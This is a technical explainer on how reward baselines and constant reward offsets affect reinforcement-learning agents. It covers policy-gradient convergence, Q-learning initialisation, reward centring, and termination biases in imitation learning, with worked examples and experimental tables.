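With two actions, b* itself is safe, but Chung and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that this isn't true in general. Their counterexample uses natural policy gradient on the same three-action task, but with equal starting probabilities. At the start, b* is the average of 1, 0.7 and 0, or about 0.57. This is below the second-best action's reward of 0.7, so drawing that action makes it more likely to be drawn again.

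If the agent keeps choosing the second-best action, b* falls towards 0.5, because the other two actions become unlikely and so get more weight in the formula. The effective reward for the second-best action therefore grows from about 0.13 towards 0.2. The action's probability approaches one exponentially fast, and the agent has a positive probability of never choosing another action.

A baseline between 0.7 and 1, such as 0.85, is noisier but avoids the problem. Only the best action has a positive effective reward, so drawing it makes it more likely. Drawing either of the others makes the drawn action less likely, which also helps the best one. The agent converges to the best action with probability one. Chung and colleagues call this a gap baseline because it lies in the gap between the two highest rewards. They conclude that a good baseline gives positive effective returns to good behaviour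 and negative ones to the rest, and that this matters more than low variance.

Placing a baseline in the gap is hard because the designer needs to know roughly what rewards the two best actions give, which is usually what the agent is trying to find out. The state value is a more realistic option, and Chung and colleagues explain why it tends to be safer than b*. As the agent learns, good actions become likely and their gradients shrink, so b* gives them little weight. The state value weights them by their full probability, so it is usually higher. In the example with Y at 90 per cent, the state value is 10.9 and b* is 10.1.

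### Why the state value prevents lock-in

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that natural policy gradient converges to the best action with probability one if it uses the state value as its baseline. The expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Without a baseline, the same method can converge to a bad action.

Lower variance can't fully explain the improvement. Because natural policy gradient divides each update by π(a), the average squared size of the update without a baseline is the sum of r(a)²/π(a) over all actions. With the state value V as the baseline, each term becomes (r(a) − V)²/π(a). These terms are usually smaller, but they still grow without limit as π(a) approaches zero. If the policy almost always selects the action with reward 0.7 and the best action has a probability of one in a million, the best action's term alone is about 90,000.

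The baseline limits how much the agent strengthens an action that it keeps repeating. As the probability of an action a approaches 1, the average reward V approaches r(a), so r(a) − V approaches zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, this difference is at most 1 − π(a). Suppose the second-best action has a probability of 98 per cent and the other two have 1 per cent each. The average reward is 0.696, so the second-best action's effective reward is only 0.004, compared with 0.7 without a baseline.

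If the agent draws the same action t times in a row, its preference for that action now grows only in proportion to log t, and the probability of doing something else shrinks no faster than 1/t. The agent is therefore certain to try another action eventually, as with ordinary policy gradient. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* calls such updates less aggressive because they shrink the probability of doing something else more slowly during such a run.

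Subtracting the baseline can also make the dominant action less likely. In the same example, a single draw of the worst action at a step size of 0.1 nearly eliminates that action. The average reward then rises to about 0.703, above the second-best action's reward of 0.7, so every further draw of the second-best action makes it less likely. In general, if each action's reward is fixed, no update lowers the policy's expected reward, because drawing an action makes it more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if its reward is below average.

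With random rewards, a good action sometimes gets a low reward, and the agent mistakenly makes it less likely. To guarantee progress on average, the proof uses a learning rate proportional to π(a)|r(a) − V|. Computing this rate requires the action's true average reward, which a real agent doesn't know. The factor π(a) also cancels the division by π(a) in the update, so the steps stay bounded. The contrast between unbounded variance and reliable convergence is therefore clearest when rewards are fixed.

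Convergence can also be very slow. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95. Rewards were very noisy, with the best action giving either about −2 or about 4. The agent started with an 88 per cent probability of choosing the second-best action and mostly chose it for about 8 million steps before switching to the best one. From a uniform start with fixed rewards, the average shortfall over 20 runs fell at the predicted rate of 1/t.

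### Tasks with many states

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* extends the convergence proof to any discounted task with a finite number of states and actions. The agent still converges at a rate of 1/t, but the proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that training can start in any state and that the agent knows the exact action and state values of its current policy. The bound on the shortfall also includes the number of states and a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million at γ = 0.99. All the simulations use a single state, and the effect of estimating the baseline remains an open question.

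Chung and colleagues have no proof for problems with many states, but they ran experiments. One used a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent started in one room, the two neighbouring rooms contained goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room contained a goal worth 1. The farthest goal was still the best after discounting. The agent used natural policy gradient with exact action values, and the baseline in each state was the variance-minimising one plus or minus a constant.

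The results resembled those for bandits. With lower baselines, the policy's entropy fell faster and the agent tended to get stuck. At the lowest setting, b* − 1, it settled on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the policy kept more entropy and the agent earned more reward, but never fully converged to the best policy.

Chung and colleagues used ordinary policy gradient with constant baselines on a smaller grid, which had a nearby goal worth 0.8 and a more distant one worth 1. Negative baselines made the agent settle faster, sometimes on inferior behaviour. Higher baselines made it more likely to find the best policy, but a very high baseline adds enough variance to hurt performance.

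The evidence is weaker for ordinary policy gradient in the four-room task. Adding or subtracting the same constant made little difference, possibly because the constants were poorly matched to the normal updates. The gap between an action's value and b* ranged from about 0.001 to 0.1, even within one episode. When the experimenters scaled the shift to this gap, higher baselines again kept more entropy, but this time the agent earned less reward. They do not fully understand why the two methods differ, and suggest that step sizes and the task's structure may both contribute.

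## Constant offsets when the agent learns action values

Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly and can remove an offset from the update by subtracting a baseline. Many other agents instead estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. The estimates typically start at zero, and a constant offset determines whether zero is above or below the true values.

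### A Q-learning update

The best-known method of this kind is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates a single estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error.

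Suppose an agent in a single state chooses between X (reward 10) and Y (reward 11) at every step, forever, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Always choosing Y is worth 11/(1 − 0.9) = 110, and choosing X once and Y from then on is worth 10 + 0.9 × 110 = 109. Both estimates start at zero, and the agent tries X first. The target is 10, so Q(X) rises to 5. The next table shows four steps, first with these rewards and then with an offset of −20.

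| Step | Action (10 and 11) | Q(X) | Q(Y) | Action (−10 and −9) | Q(X) | Q(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 5 | 0 | X | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | X | 9.75 | 0 | Y | −5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | X | 14.26 | 0 | Y | −5 | −8.78 |
| 4 | X | 18.55 | 0 | X | −9.75 | −8.78 |

With the original rewards, the agent never tries Y. Q(X) climbs towards 100, the value of choosing X forever, while Q(Y) stays at zero. With the offset, each trial lowers the Q-value of the action tried, so the agent soon switches to the other one. It goes back and forth until Q(X) drops below −90, then stays with Y.

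Most practical agents also take a random action on a small share of steps, a rule called ε-greedy. This would lead the first agent to Y, but only after several random picks.

### An offset acts like a different starting estimate

We can work out exactly what the offset does. Let Q′ be the estimates of an agent that learns from rewards r + c, and define Q = Q′ − c/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the temporal-difference error gives

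(r + c) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

because c + γc/(1 − γ) equals c/(1 − γ). The two agents make the same corrections and rank the actions in the same order. Adding c to every reward and starting at zero is therefore the same as keeping the original rewards and starting at −c/(1 − γ).

In the example, the offset of −20 has the same effect as starting both estimates at 200. The first trial of X then lowers its estimate to 195, which is 200 more than the −5 in the table. Starting above the true values is called optimistic initialisation. An untried action then has a higher estimate than one the agent has tried, so the agent explores even if it always picks the action with the highest estimate. With the original rewards, a starting value of zero is pessimistic, because the true values are about 110.

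The sign of the reward doesn't by itself affect exploration here. An agent that receives rewards of 10 and 11 and starts its estimates at 200 explores just as thoroughly as one that receives negative rewards and starts its estimates at zero. Negative rewards encourage exploration only because programmers usually start the estimates at or near zero.

Wiewiora and colleagues established this equivalence for tables of values in 2003. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended it to neural networks, where the same argument applies because subtracting a fixed constant from a network's output does not change its gradients. The equivalence requires a task without terminal states, because their values stay at zero whatever the offset.

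### Searching for a goal with a penalty per step

Where the reward scale puts zero can decide whether a search is feasible. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) studies an agent that has to find a goal in an unknown environment. In the basic case, there are n states, each action always has the same result in a given state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 1, always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and starts all its estimates at zero.

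If this agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, all its estimates stay at zero until it first reaches the goal. Until then, it has no record of what it has tried and can do no better than wander at random. In some environments, the average search time grows exponentially with n. If the reward is instead −1 for every action, each action lowers an estimate, and the worst-case search time grows only in proportion to n³.

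A corridor of 22 rooms shows how large the difference can be. The first room has one door, which leads to the second. Each of the next 20 rooms has a door to the next room and a door back to the first, and the last room is the goal. An agent that picks doors at random needs about 3.1 million steps on average to reach it. With a penalty of −1 per step and no discounting, Q-learning needs at most 671 steps.

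The limit of 671 comes from a counting argument. Let U(s) be the highest estimate in state s. Each step changes one estimate by −1 + U(s′) − U(s). The U terms cancel along the agent's path, so when the agent reaches the goal, the sum of all estimates has fallen by exactly the number of steps taken. But no estimate can fall below the true value of its action, which is minus the number of steps to the goal. In the corridor these step counts add up to 671. An environment with n states has at most about n² different actions, each at most n steps from the goal, which gives the n³ bound.

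Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, proved that the same bound holds without the penalty, using the goal-only reward with discounting, provided the estimates start at 1 instead of 0. Subtracting 1 from the goal-only rewards would also work, because every step before the goal would then give −1.

No method that starts without knowledge of the environment has a better worst case than order n³, where n is the number of states. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons described an environment in which any such method can need n³/6 − n/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. An agent that builds a map can do much better in other environments. In one of theirs, with 101 states, Q-learning can take at least 62,475 steps, while a version that uses a map to take the shortest known route to the next untried action needs at most 3,974.

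Optimistic starting values are less reliable when an action's outcome is random. Suppose an action leads to a state near the goal half the time and to a distant one otherwise. If it leads to the distant state on the first few tries, its estimate can fall below its true value. An agent that always picks the highest estimate may then never try it again, a problem that Koenig, following Kaelbling, describes as "sticking". Agents in these environments need another source of exploration or a more careful form of optimism. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022) analysed an optimistic version of Q-learning that works in any environment. The time it takes to approach its long-run performance grows only polynomially with the complexity of its state representation and the time needed to evaluate the best policy it can represent.

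### Shifting rewards for neural networks

In a table, the estimate for an untried action stays at its starting value, but in a neural network, an update for one action can change the estimates for others. The optimism may therefore fade before the agent has acted on it. Sun and colleagues assume that estimates for very unfamiliar actions stay near their starting values, and their experiments give some idea of how well this works in practice.

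The first experiments used ordinary Q-learning in a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In mazes of size 2, 5 and 10, a negative reward shift made little difference. At sizes 15 and 20, the agent learned much more efficiently with the shift than with ε-greedy exploration alone. In the main maze experiment, the shift also outperformed a method that adds a bonus for rarely visited states.

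Next they tested a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of action values with a neural network, on four small grid mazes and a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Shifting the rewards by −0.5 improved exploration. They also combined the network with random network distillation, which gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus is the prediction error of one network trained to match the output of another, fixed network. At the start of training, everything is unfamiliar, so the bonus acts like a positive offset on all rewards.

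The deep Q-network performed worse with the bonus than without it. Subtracting a constant so that the bonus was never positive made the network perform better than it did without a bonus. Shifts between −1 and −2.5 worked well, but much larger ones caused so much exploration that learning slowed.

Results on simulated robots were similar. In two robot-arm tasks, the usual reward is 0 when the arm succeeds and −1 otherwise. Adding 1 to both rewards drastically slowed learning. In Humanoid, a simulated figure learns to walk, and good agents earn about 5 per step. Subtracting 5 from each reward raised final performance by about 60 per cent, while adding 5 lowered it. The Humanoid result is harder to interpret because a fall ends the episode, so the shift also changes how much the agent loses by falling.

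Learning from a fixed dataset calls for the opposite shift, a positive one. The agent can't test its estimates by trying actions, so if an action missing from the data starts with a high estimate, the agent may choose it and never correct the mistake. A positive shift makes the starting estimates pessimistic, which favours actions that the data support.

Sun and colleagues tested this by adding constants to the rewards in datasets of 10,000 recorded steps from simulated walking and hopping robots. They used BCQ and CQL, two methods designed for fixed data. Positive shifts improved results and negative shifts made them worse. A shift of +8, which at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to lowering every starting estimate by 800, usually worked well.

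The best shift size varied, however. CQL, which already lowers its estimates for actions outside the data, was more sensitive to the constant. On one hopping dataset, +1 worked better than +8 and larger shifts held learning back, while on a walking dataset +50 worked better than +8. Sun and colleagues have no theory for choosing the constant. For agents that collect their own data, they suggest avoiding the choice by training three value networks with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 and picking one at random to guide the policy. This outperformed the standard method, TD3, on all five robot tasks tested.

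### Subtracting the average reward

An alternative is to remove the offset altogether. In continuing tasks, Naik and colleagues do this by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. They justify it with a decomposition of the state value that goes back to Blackwell's work in 1962:

V(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

Here r(π) is the average reward per step under policy π. The relative value ṽ(s) is the total extra reward the agent can expect from starting in state s, compared with earning the average at every step. The remaining term e(s) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. An offset changes only the first term, which is the same in every state.

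The table applies this to the earlier three-state loop, where the average reward is 1.

| γ | Values of A, B and C | After subtracting 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

As γ rises, the ordinary values grow without limit, while the centred ones approach 1, −1 and 0.

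The common part is slow to learn because the agent must learn it separately for each estimate. If an agent repeats one action in a single state, each update removes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the remaining error. With α = 0.5, halving the error takes 14 updates at γ = 0.9, 139 at γ = 0.99 and almost 1,400 at γ = 0.999. Centring instead represents the common part with one number, R̄, that all states share. The simplest version sets R̄ to a running average of past rewards and uses r − R̄ in place of r in the Q-learning update.

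Naik and colleagues tested centring on a queueing task in which jobs arrive with priorities 1, 2, 4 and 8. The agent earns the priority of each job it accepts and has to decide when to keep servers free for more valuable jobs. In the states the agent visited late in training, the highest action value at γ = 0.99 was about 268 without centring and 0.4 with it. At γ = 0.999, the values were about 1,434 and 0.5. Centred agents performed as well as or better than ordinary ones at every discount factor tested.

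They then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward and subtracted the constant when scoring the agents. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the five versions, even though the best policy was the same in each. Centred Q-learning learned at about the same rate in all of them. The pattern was similar in Catch, where the agent moves a crate to catch falling fruit and receives +1 for each catch and −1 for each miss. With the original rewards, ordinary Q-learning did well even at high discount factors, so centring was hardly needed. After a shift of −2, its performance varied significantly, while the centred agent was unaffected.

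### Larger tasks and larger offsets

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested four widely used algorithms on 15 continuing tasks with simulated robots. Three of them, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, learn action values with neural networks and train a policy to choose actions with high estimated values. The fourth, PPO, is a policy-gradient method that uses learned state values as a baseline.

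In one experiment, each agent trained for 3 million steps with 100 either added to or subtracted from every reward. The next table gives the results for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Each figure is the percentage change in the agent's final advantage over a random policy, measured without the offset, so −100 means the agent did no better than random.

| Algorithm | Offset −100 | Offset +100 | Offset −100, centred | Offset +100, centred |
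|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −46 | −93 | 0 | +2 |
| TD3 | −40 | −96 | 0 | +4 |
| SAC | −48 | −55 | +3 | 0 |
| PPO | −41 | −70 | +3 | +4 |

HalfCheetah was one of five tasks in which the environment resets a robot that falls or flips over and gives the agent a fixed penalty. In these tasks, an offset changed a centred agent's result by at most 8 per cent. Without centring, a shift of +100 made DDPG, TD3 and SAC perform worse than a random policy on Humanoid.

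At γ = 0.99, an offset of −100 is equivalent to starting the value estimates 10,000 too high, while the best agents in these five tasks earned only about 4 to 13 per step. An agent has to spend most of its effort bringing the estimates down, which would explain why −100 did harm even though Sun and colleagues found that negative shifts help. For DDPG and TD3, +100 did more harm than −100 in all five tasks, as one would expect if positive rewards also discourage exploration. The results for SAC and PPO were less consistent. PPO's drop in performance also shows that a baseline doesn't protect an agent if a network has to learn the offset first.

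Centring also helped when there was no offset to remove. On the 15 robot tasks, it raised the reward earned during training by an average of 51 per cent for DDPG, 22 per cent for TD3, 158 per cent for SAC and 9 per cent for PPO, measured relative to a random policy. Most of SAC's gain came from one task, Swimmer, and without it the average is about 7 per cent. Deep Q-networks gained an average of 11 per cent on six Atari games.

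High discount factors remained difficult in some tasks, even with centring. Naik and colleagues had found that centred agents kept performing well as γ approached 1, and Wan and colleagues saw something similar on Humanoid with resets. When they raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999, the ordinary DDPG agent lost 75 per cent of its advantage over a random policy, while the centred one lost only 3 per cent. But when they made the same change for a four-legged robot in a task without resets, TD3 lost about 60 per cent of its advantage without centring and 66 per cent with it. Centring removes the common part of the values, but it doesn't make distant rewards easier to predict.

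### Which average to subtract

A running average measures the reward of the policy that collects the data. Q-learning is off-policy, so it may be learning about a different policy. If R̄ is wrong by k, every value keeps an offset of k/(1 − γ).

Naik and colleagues illustrate this with seven states in a row. Leaving at the right end gives a reward of 7, leaving at the left end gives 1, and either exit returns the agent to the middle. A policy that moves left and right equally often averages a reward of 0.25 per step. When the data came from a policy that moved right 70 per cent of the time, the running average settled at about 0.5. At γ = 0.99, this error of 0.25 shifts every value by 25.

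Their solution is to update R̄ with the temporal-difference error δ from the centred Q-learning update, instead of with the reward:

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

The constant η sets how quickly R̄ adapts. If R̄ is too low, the agent's targets tend to be higher than its estimates, so δ is positive on average and R̄ rises. In the seven-state task, this gave an average much closer to 0.25. Naik and colleagues proved that the method converges for Q-learning with a table, although R̄ need not settle exactly at the average reward. In a simple special case with m state-action pairs, R̄ reaches a fraction ηm/(1 − γ + ηm) of the true average. With m = 100, η = 1/16 and γ = 0.99, this fraction is 99.8 per cent.

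Wan and colleagues found this version the most effective of the three they compared, but the running average worked surprisingly well even with off-policy algorithms. This is probably partly because these agents learn mostly from data collected by earlier versions of their own policy, so the two averages are often close.

Centring can also remove exploration that negative rewards cause. Suppose three actions give rewards of −20, −9 and −8. If estimates start at zero, each action looks worse than an untried one once the agent has tried it, so the agent tries all three. Subtracting the average of about −12.3 changes the rewards to −7.7, 3.3 and 4.3. The second action then looks better than an untried one, so an agent that tries it before the third has no reason to switch. This remains true if R̄ rises towards −9 as the agent repeats the second action, because the centred reward approaches zero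 without becoming negative.

The benefits of centring outweighed this loss in two of Naik and colleagues' tasks, pushing a puck towards a moving target and balancing a pendulum. Both tasks penalised distance from the goal, so the ordinary agents started with optimistic estimates, but the centred agents still learned much faster. All the agents took a random action on 10 per cent of steps, so they did not need negative rewards to keep exploring.

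## Constant offsets when episodes can end

A constant offset can change the best policy if the agent's actions affect when an episode ends, but not in a task that never ends.

### Paying or charging for time

Adding c to the reward on each of the T steps of an episode changes the return by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a constant offset of c = 1 adds 9.6 to the discounted return of a 10-step episode, 63.4 for 100 steps and 100 for an episode that never ends. Without discounting, the offset adds cT over T steps. A positive offset therefore rewards the agent for longer episodes, and a negative one penalises it for them.

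The episodic pole-balancing task gives +1 for every step without a fall and 0 for a fall. If we subtract 1 from every reward, a fall gives −1 and every other step gives 0. Keeping the pole up is still best, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a later fall. If we subtract 2, a fall gives −2 and every other step gives −1. At γ = 0.99, balancing the pole forever then has a return of −100, so the best policy is to drop it at once.

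Now suppose a robot has to take n ordinary steps, each with a reward of c, and then a final step into a goal, which gives 10 and ends the episode. At γ = 0.99 its return is

100c(1 − γⁿ) + 10γⁿ = 100c + (10 − 100c)γⁿ

The factor γⁿ shrinks as n grows, so finishing later moves the last term closer to zero. If c is below 0.1, then 10 − 100c is positive and the robot should finish as soon as it can. If c is above 0.1, the last term is negative and the robot does best by never finishing. The next table adds another way to end the episode, a crash with a reward of −1.

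| Reward per step | Goal after 10 steps | Goal after 80 steps | Never finishing | Crashing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 10.96 | 15.52 | 20 | −1 |
| +0.05 | 9.52 | 7.24 | 5 | −1 |
| 0 | 9.04 | 4.48 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.1 | 8.09 | −1.05 | −10 | −1 |

With a reward of −0.1 per step, a robot 10 steps from the goal should head for it, but one 80 or more steps away gets a higher return by crashing. A crash penalty of 10 would prevent this, because even a robot that never finishes loses only 10 in step penalties.

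A baseline has no such effect. In any given state, it subtracts the same amount from the value of every action, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Reward centring, however, is an offset, because it subtracts the average reward from every step but not from the zero that follows the end of the episode. The theorem on potential-based shaping does not make the offset harmless, because in an episodic task the potential must be zero at the terminal state.

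### When ending early is only a trap

A game with the same numbers became popular on the Chinese internet. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter summary of a Chinese article, simulated wolves received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for every second without a catch. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolves had become worse at catching sheep and learned to run into a rock instead.

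Without discounting, a crash carries the same penalty as 10 seconds of chasing. Crashing is therefore better for a wolf that never catches a sheep, but a wolf that can catch one within 110 seconds does better by hunting. One of the designers attributed the crashing to too little training, and with more iterations the wolf did learn to catch sheep, so crashing was not the best policy.

Positive rewards can cause a similar problem. Designers of simulated walking tasks often add a survival bonus, a constant reward for every time step until the figure falls. In the Humanoid task the bonus is 5, so a figure that stands still for 1,000 time steps earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, point out that other researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success.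 A motionless figure easily passes the first and comes close to the second.

Their own training method makes small random changes to the policy's parameters in two opposite directions and runs an episode with each changed policy. It then moves the parameters towards the better of the two, by an amount that depends on the difference in total reward. The bonus cancels out of this difference if both episodes last equally long, so it matters only when one policy falls sooner than the other.

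Early attempts at walking often end in a fall, so the bonus discouraged them, and the search settled on policies that stood still for a thousand steps. A figure that walks without falling earns the bonus plus a reward for speed, so standing still was not the best policy here either. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training but kept it for testing, and their best Humanoid policies then scored more than 11,500. Mania and colleagues suspect that the designers added the bonus to help policies that choose actions at random, since random movements keep the body from standing still anyway. The shift of −5 that helped Sun and colleagues' agents on Humanoid exactly cancels this bonus.

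### Learned rewards with a fixed sign

The sign of the reward can also come from a formula chosen without considering episode length. In adversarial imitation learning, a neural network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's recorded demonstrations. For each state-action pair, it outputs D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. Researchers have used three formulas to convert D into a reward, all of which give the agent more reward when D is higher.

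| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative: ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Neutral: ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rank actions in the same order on any single step, but they create very different incentives for episode length. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) distinguishes two resulting errors: survival bias, a tendency to prolong the episode to collect more positive rewards, and termination bias, a tendency to end it early to avoid further negative ones.

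*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows survival bias in a task with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent can also move back from state 2 to state 1. If it does so once before finishing, it makes the move from state 1 to state 2 twice, and an ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 for that move, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back.

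The positive formula turns these outputs into rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99 the detour earns 2.44 and the expert's direct route earns 1.78, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the move back as a mistake. The direct route would earn more only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the last one.

Jena and colleagues calculate how high the discount factor γ must be for looping to earn more than finishing the episode. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step before the end, finishing earns R. If the agent instead alternates indefinitely between a wrong action and a right one, starting with the wrong one, its discounted return is γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²). This is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618, and about 50R at γ = 0.99.

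The right sign can also make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5, so the positive formula gave a reward of 0.69 on every step, whatever the agent did. They tested it on Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward and the episode ends if it falls. The agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, without using any demonstrations. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. A respectable score on a task like this therefore doesn't prove the agent has learned anything from the expert.

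The same formula failed on two tasks in which speed mattered. A simulated robot arm had to touch a given block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. The agent completely failed to imitate the 600 demonstrations that people had recorded using a virtual-reality headset.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a minimal test for both biases in *DERAIL*. An episode lasts at most 10 steps. The agent can go back and forth between two states or move to a third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version of the task, where the agent should keep the episode going as long as possible, and −1 in the other, where it should end the episode as soon as possible. Each method learned from an optimal expert's demonstrations and was run with 15 random seeds.

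Two of three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning matched the expert when the rewards were +1 and did worse than random when they were −1. The third did the reverse. An implementation that learned the task from the demonstrations would have matched the expert in both tests, so a benchmark with only one of them would have made a biased implementation look as good as the expert.

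Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns a reward by comparing short clips of behaviour. The clips were all the same length, so in this task they all had the same total reward, and comparing them gave no information about when to stop. The learned reward stayed at its random starting values, and performance ranged from expert level to random.

### Giving the end state a value

These failures have a common source, the reward of zero that follows the end of an episode. We can describe a finished episode as one in which the agent has entered an absorbing state, where it stays forever whatever it does. By convention, each of these endless steps pays zero. If each pays r_end instead, the return from the last real step, with reward r_T, becomes

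r_T + γr_end/(1 − γ)

Every episode is now infinitely long. Adding an offset c to every reward, including r_end, raises all returns by c/(1 − γ), so it is as harmless as in a continuing task. In the robot example with a reward of 0.2 per step, continuing to give that reward after the goal makes the goal worth 29.8 instead of 10. The return is then 20 + 9.8γⁿ, so the robot should finish as soon as it can.

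Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator learn r_end. They add a marker to each state showing whether the episode has ended, and they include the absorbing state in both the expert's data and the agent's. If the expert's episodes end and the agent's don't, the discriminator learns to give the absorbing state a high reward. The agent learns the value of that state one update at a time, because inserting the formula directly made training much less stable. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks it had failed before.

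The repair also helped with the neutral formula, which can produce rewards of either sign. Early in training, the agent imitates the expert poorly and the discriminator easily identifies it, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents often ended episodes early instead of learning to imitate the expert.

A single end state is not enough if success and failure both end the episode. Jena and colleagues compared the methods on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door always ends the episode. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava, and only reaching the goal counts as success.

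Training used 1,000 expert demonstrations per task, and testing used 20 episodes for each of three random seeds. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the "constant" rows, the discriminator always outputs 0.5, so the agent gets no information from the demonstrations.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
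| Positive, constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Negative, constant | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned end-state reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With positive rewards, the agents stayed until the time limit in every task. A constant negative reward was enough to solve Empty, where the only way out is through the goal. In GoToDoor, it sent the agent to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. With the learned end-state reward, the agent did no better there than picking a door at random, because it is rewarded for reaching the end state and all four doors lead to the same end state.

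The neutral formula did best throughout. With an ideal discriminator that gives +R for the expert's action and −R for any other, finishing returns R, alternating between wrong and right actions returns −R/(1 + γ), and ending the episode early with a wrong action returns −R. This argument depends on the discriminator balancing positive and negative rewards, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that balance missing early in training. The grid experiments also used few seeds and a modified version of the end-state method, so they are better evidence for the problem with multiple endings than for a general ranking.

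### What a value of zero does to a learning update

When an agent learns values, most software leaves the next state's estimated value out of the learning target on the last step of an episode, which amounts to setting it to zero. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, points out that this zero is neutral only if rewards average about zero. Positive rewards make the end look worse than the states before it, and negative rewards make it look better.

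Kobayashi tested the effect on a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to keep upright. The original rewards are positive, with a maximum of 10 per step, and a fall ends the episode. Subtracting 10 from every reward makes them negative. Kobayashi used two algorithms, one based on PPO and one based on SAC, and trained agents for 2,000 episodes with each of 12 random seeds. The next table gives their average scores on the original scale.

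| Value after the end | PPO, positive | PPO, negative | SAC, positive | SAC, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| Estimated as if the episode continued | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Deliberately underestimated | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

With negative rewards and a value of zero after the episode ends, both algorithms learned to fall almost immediately. This was useless for balancing the pendulum, but it was a better policy for the rewards they received. An agent that balances for 1,000 steps and scores 9,358 on the original scale scores −642 on the shifted one, while an agent that falls after four steps with a score of 36 scores −4. Kobayashi treats the result as a failure of learning because an offset should leave the best policy unchanged, but that is true only if the task continues after the fall.

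Kobayashi's remedy, in the last row, estimates the final state's value as if the episode continued, then subtracts a penalty. When γ is close to 1, the penalty is about an eighth of the sum of two gaps. The first is between the values of the last two states. The second is between the value of the state before the end and the value it would have if its latest reward repeated forever. Both gaps are small if the situation has settled, as when a robot arm is resting on its target, and large if something has suddenly gone wrong.

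The method does not always help. On a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, the SAC-based agent scored 66 with the method and 135 when it instead treated the episode as continuing. The penalty also applies to successful endings, so it can cause unnecessary exploration.

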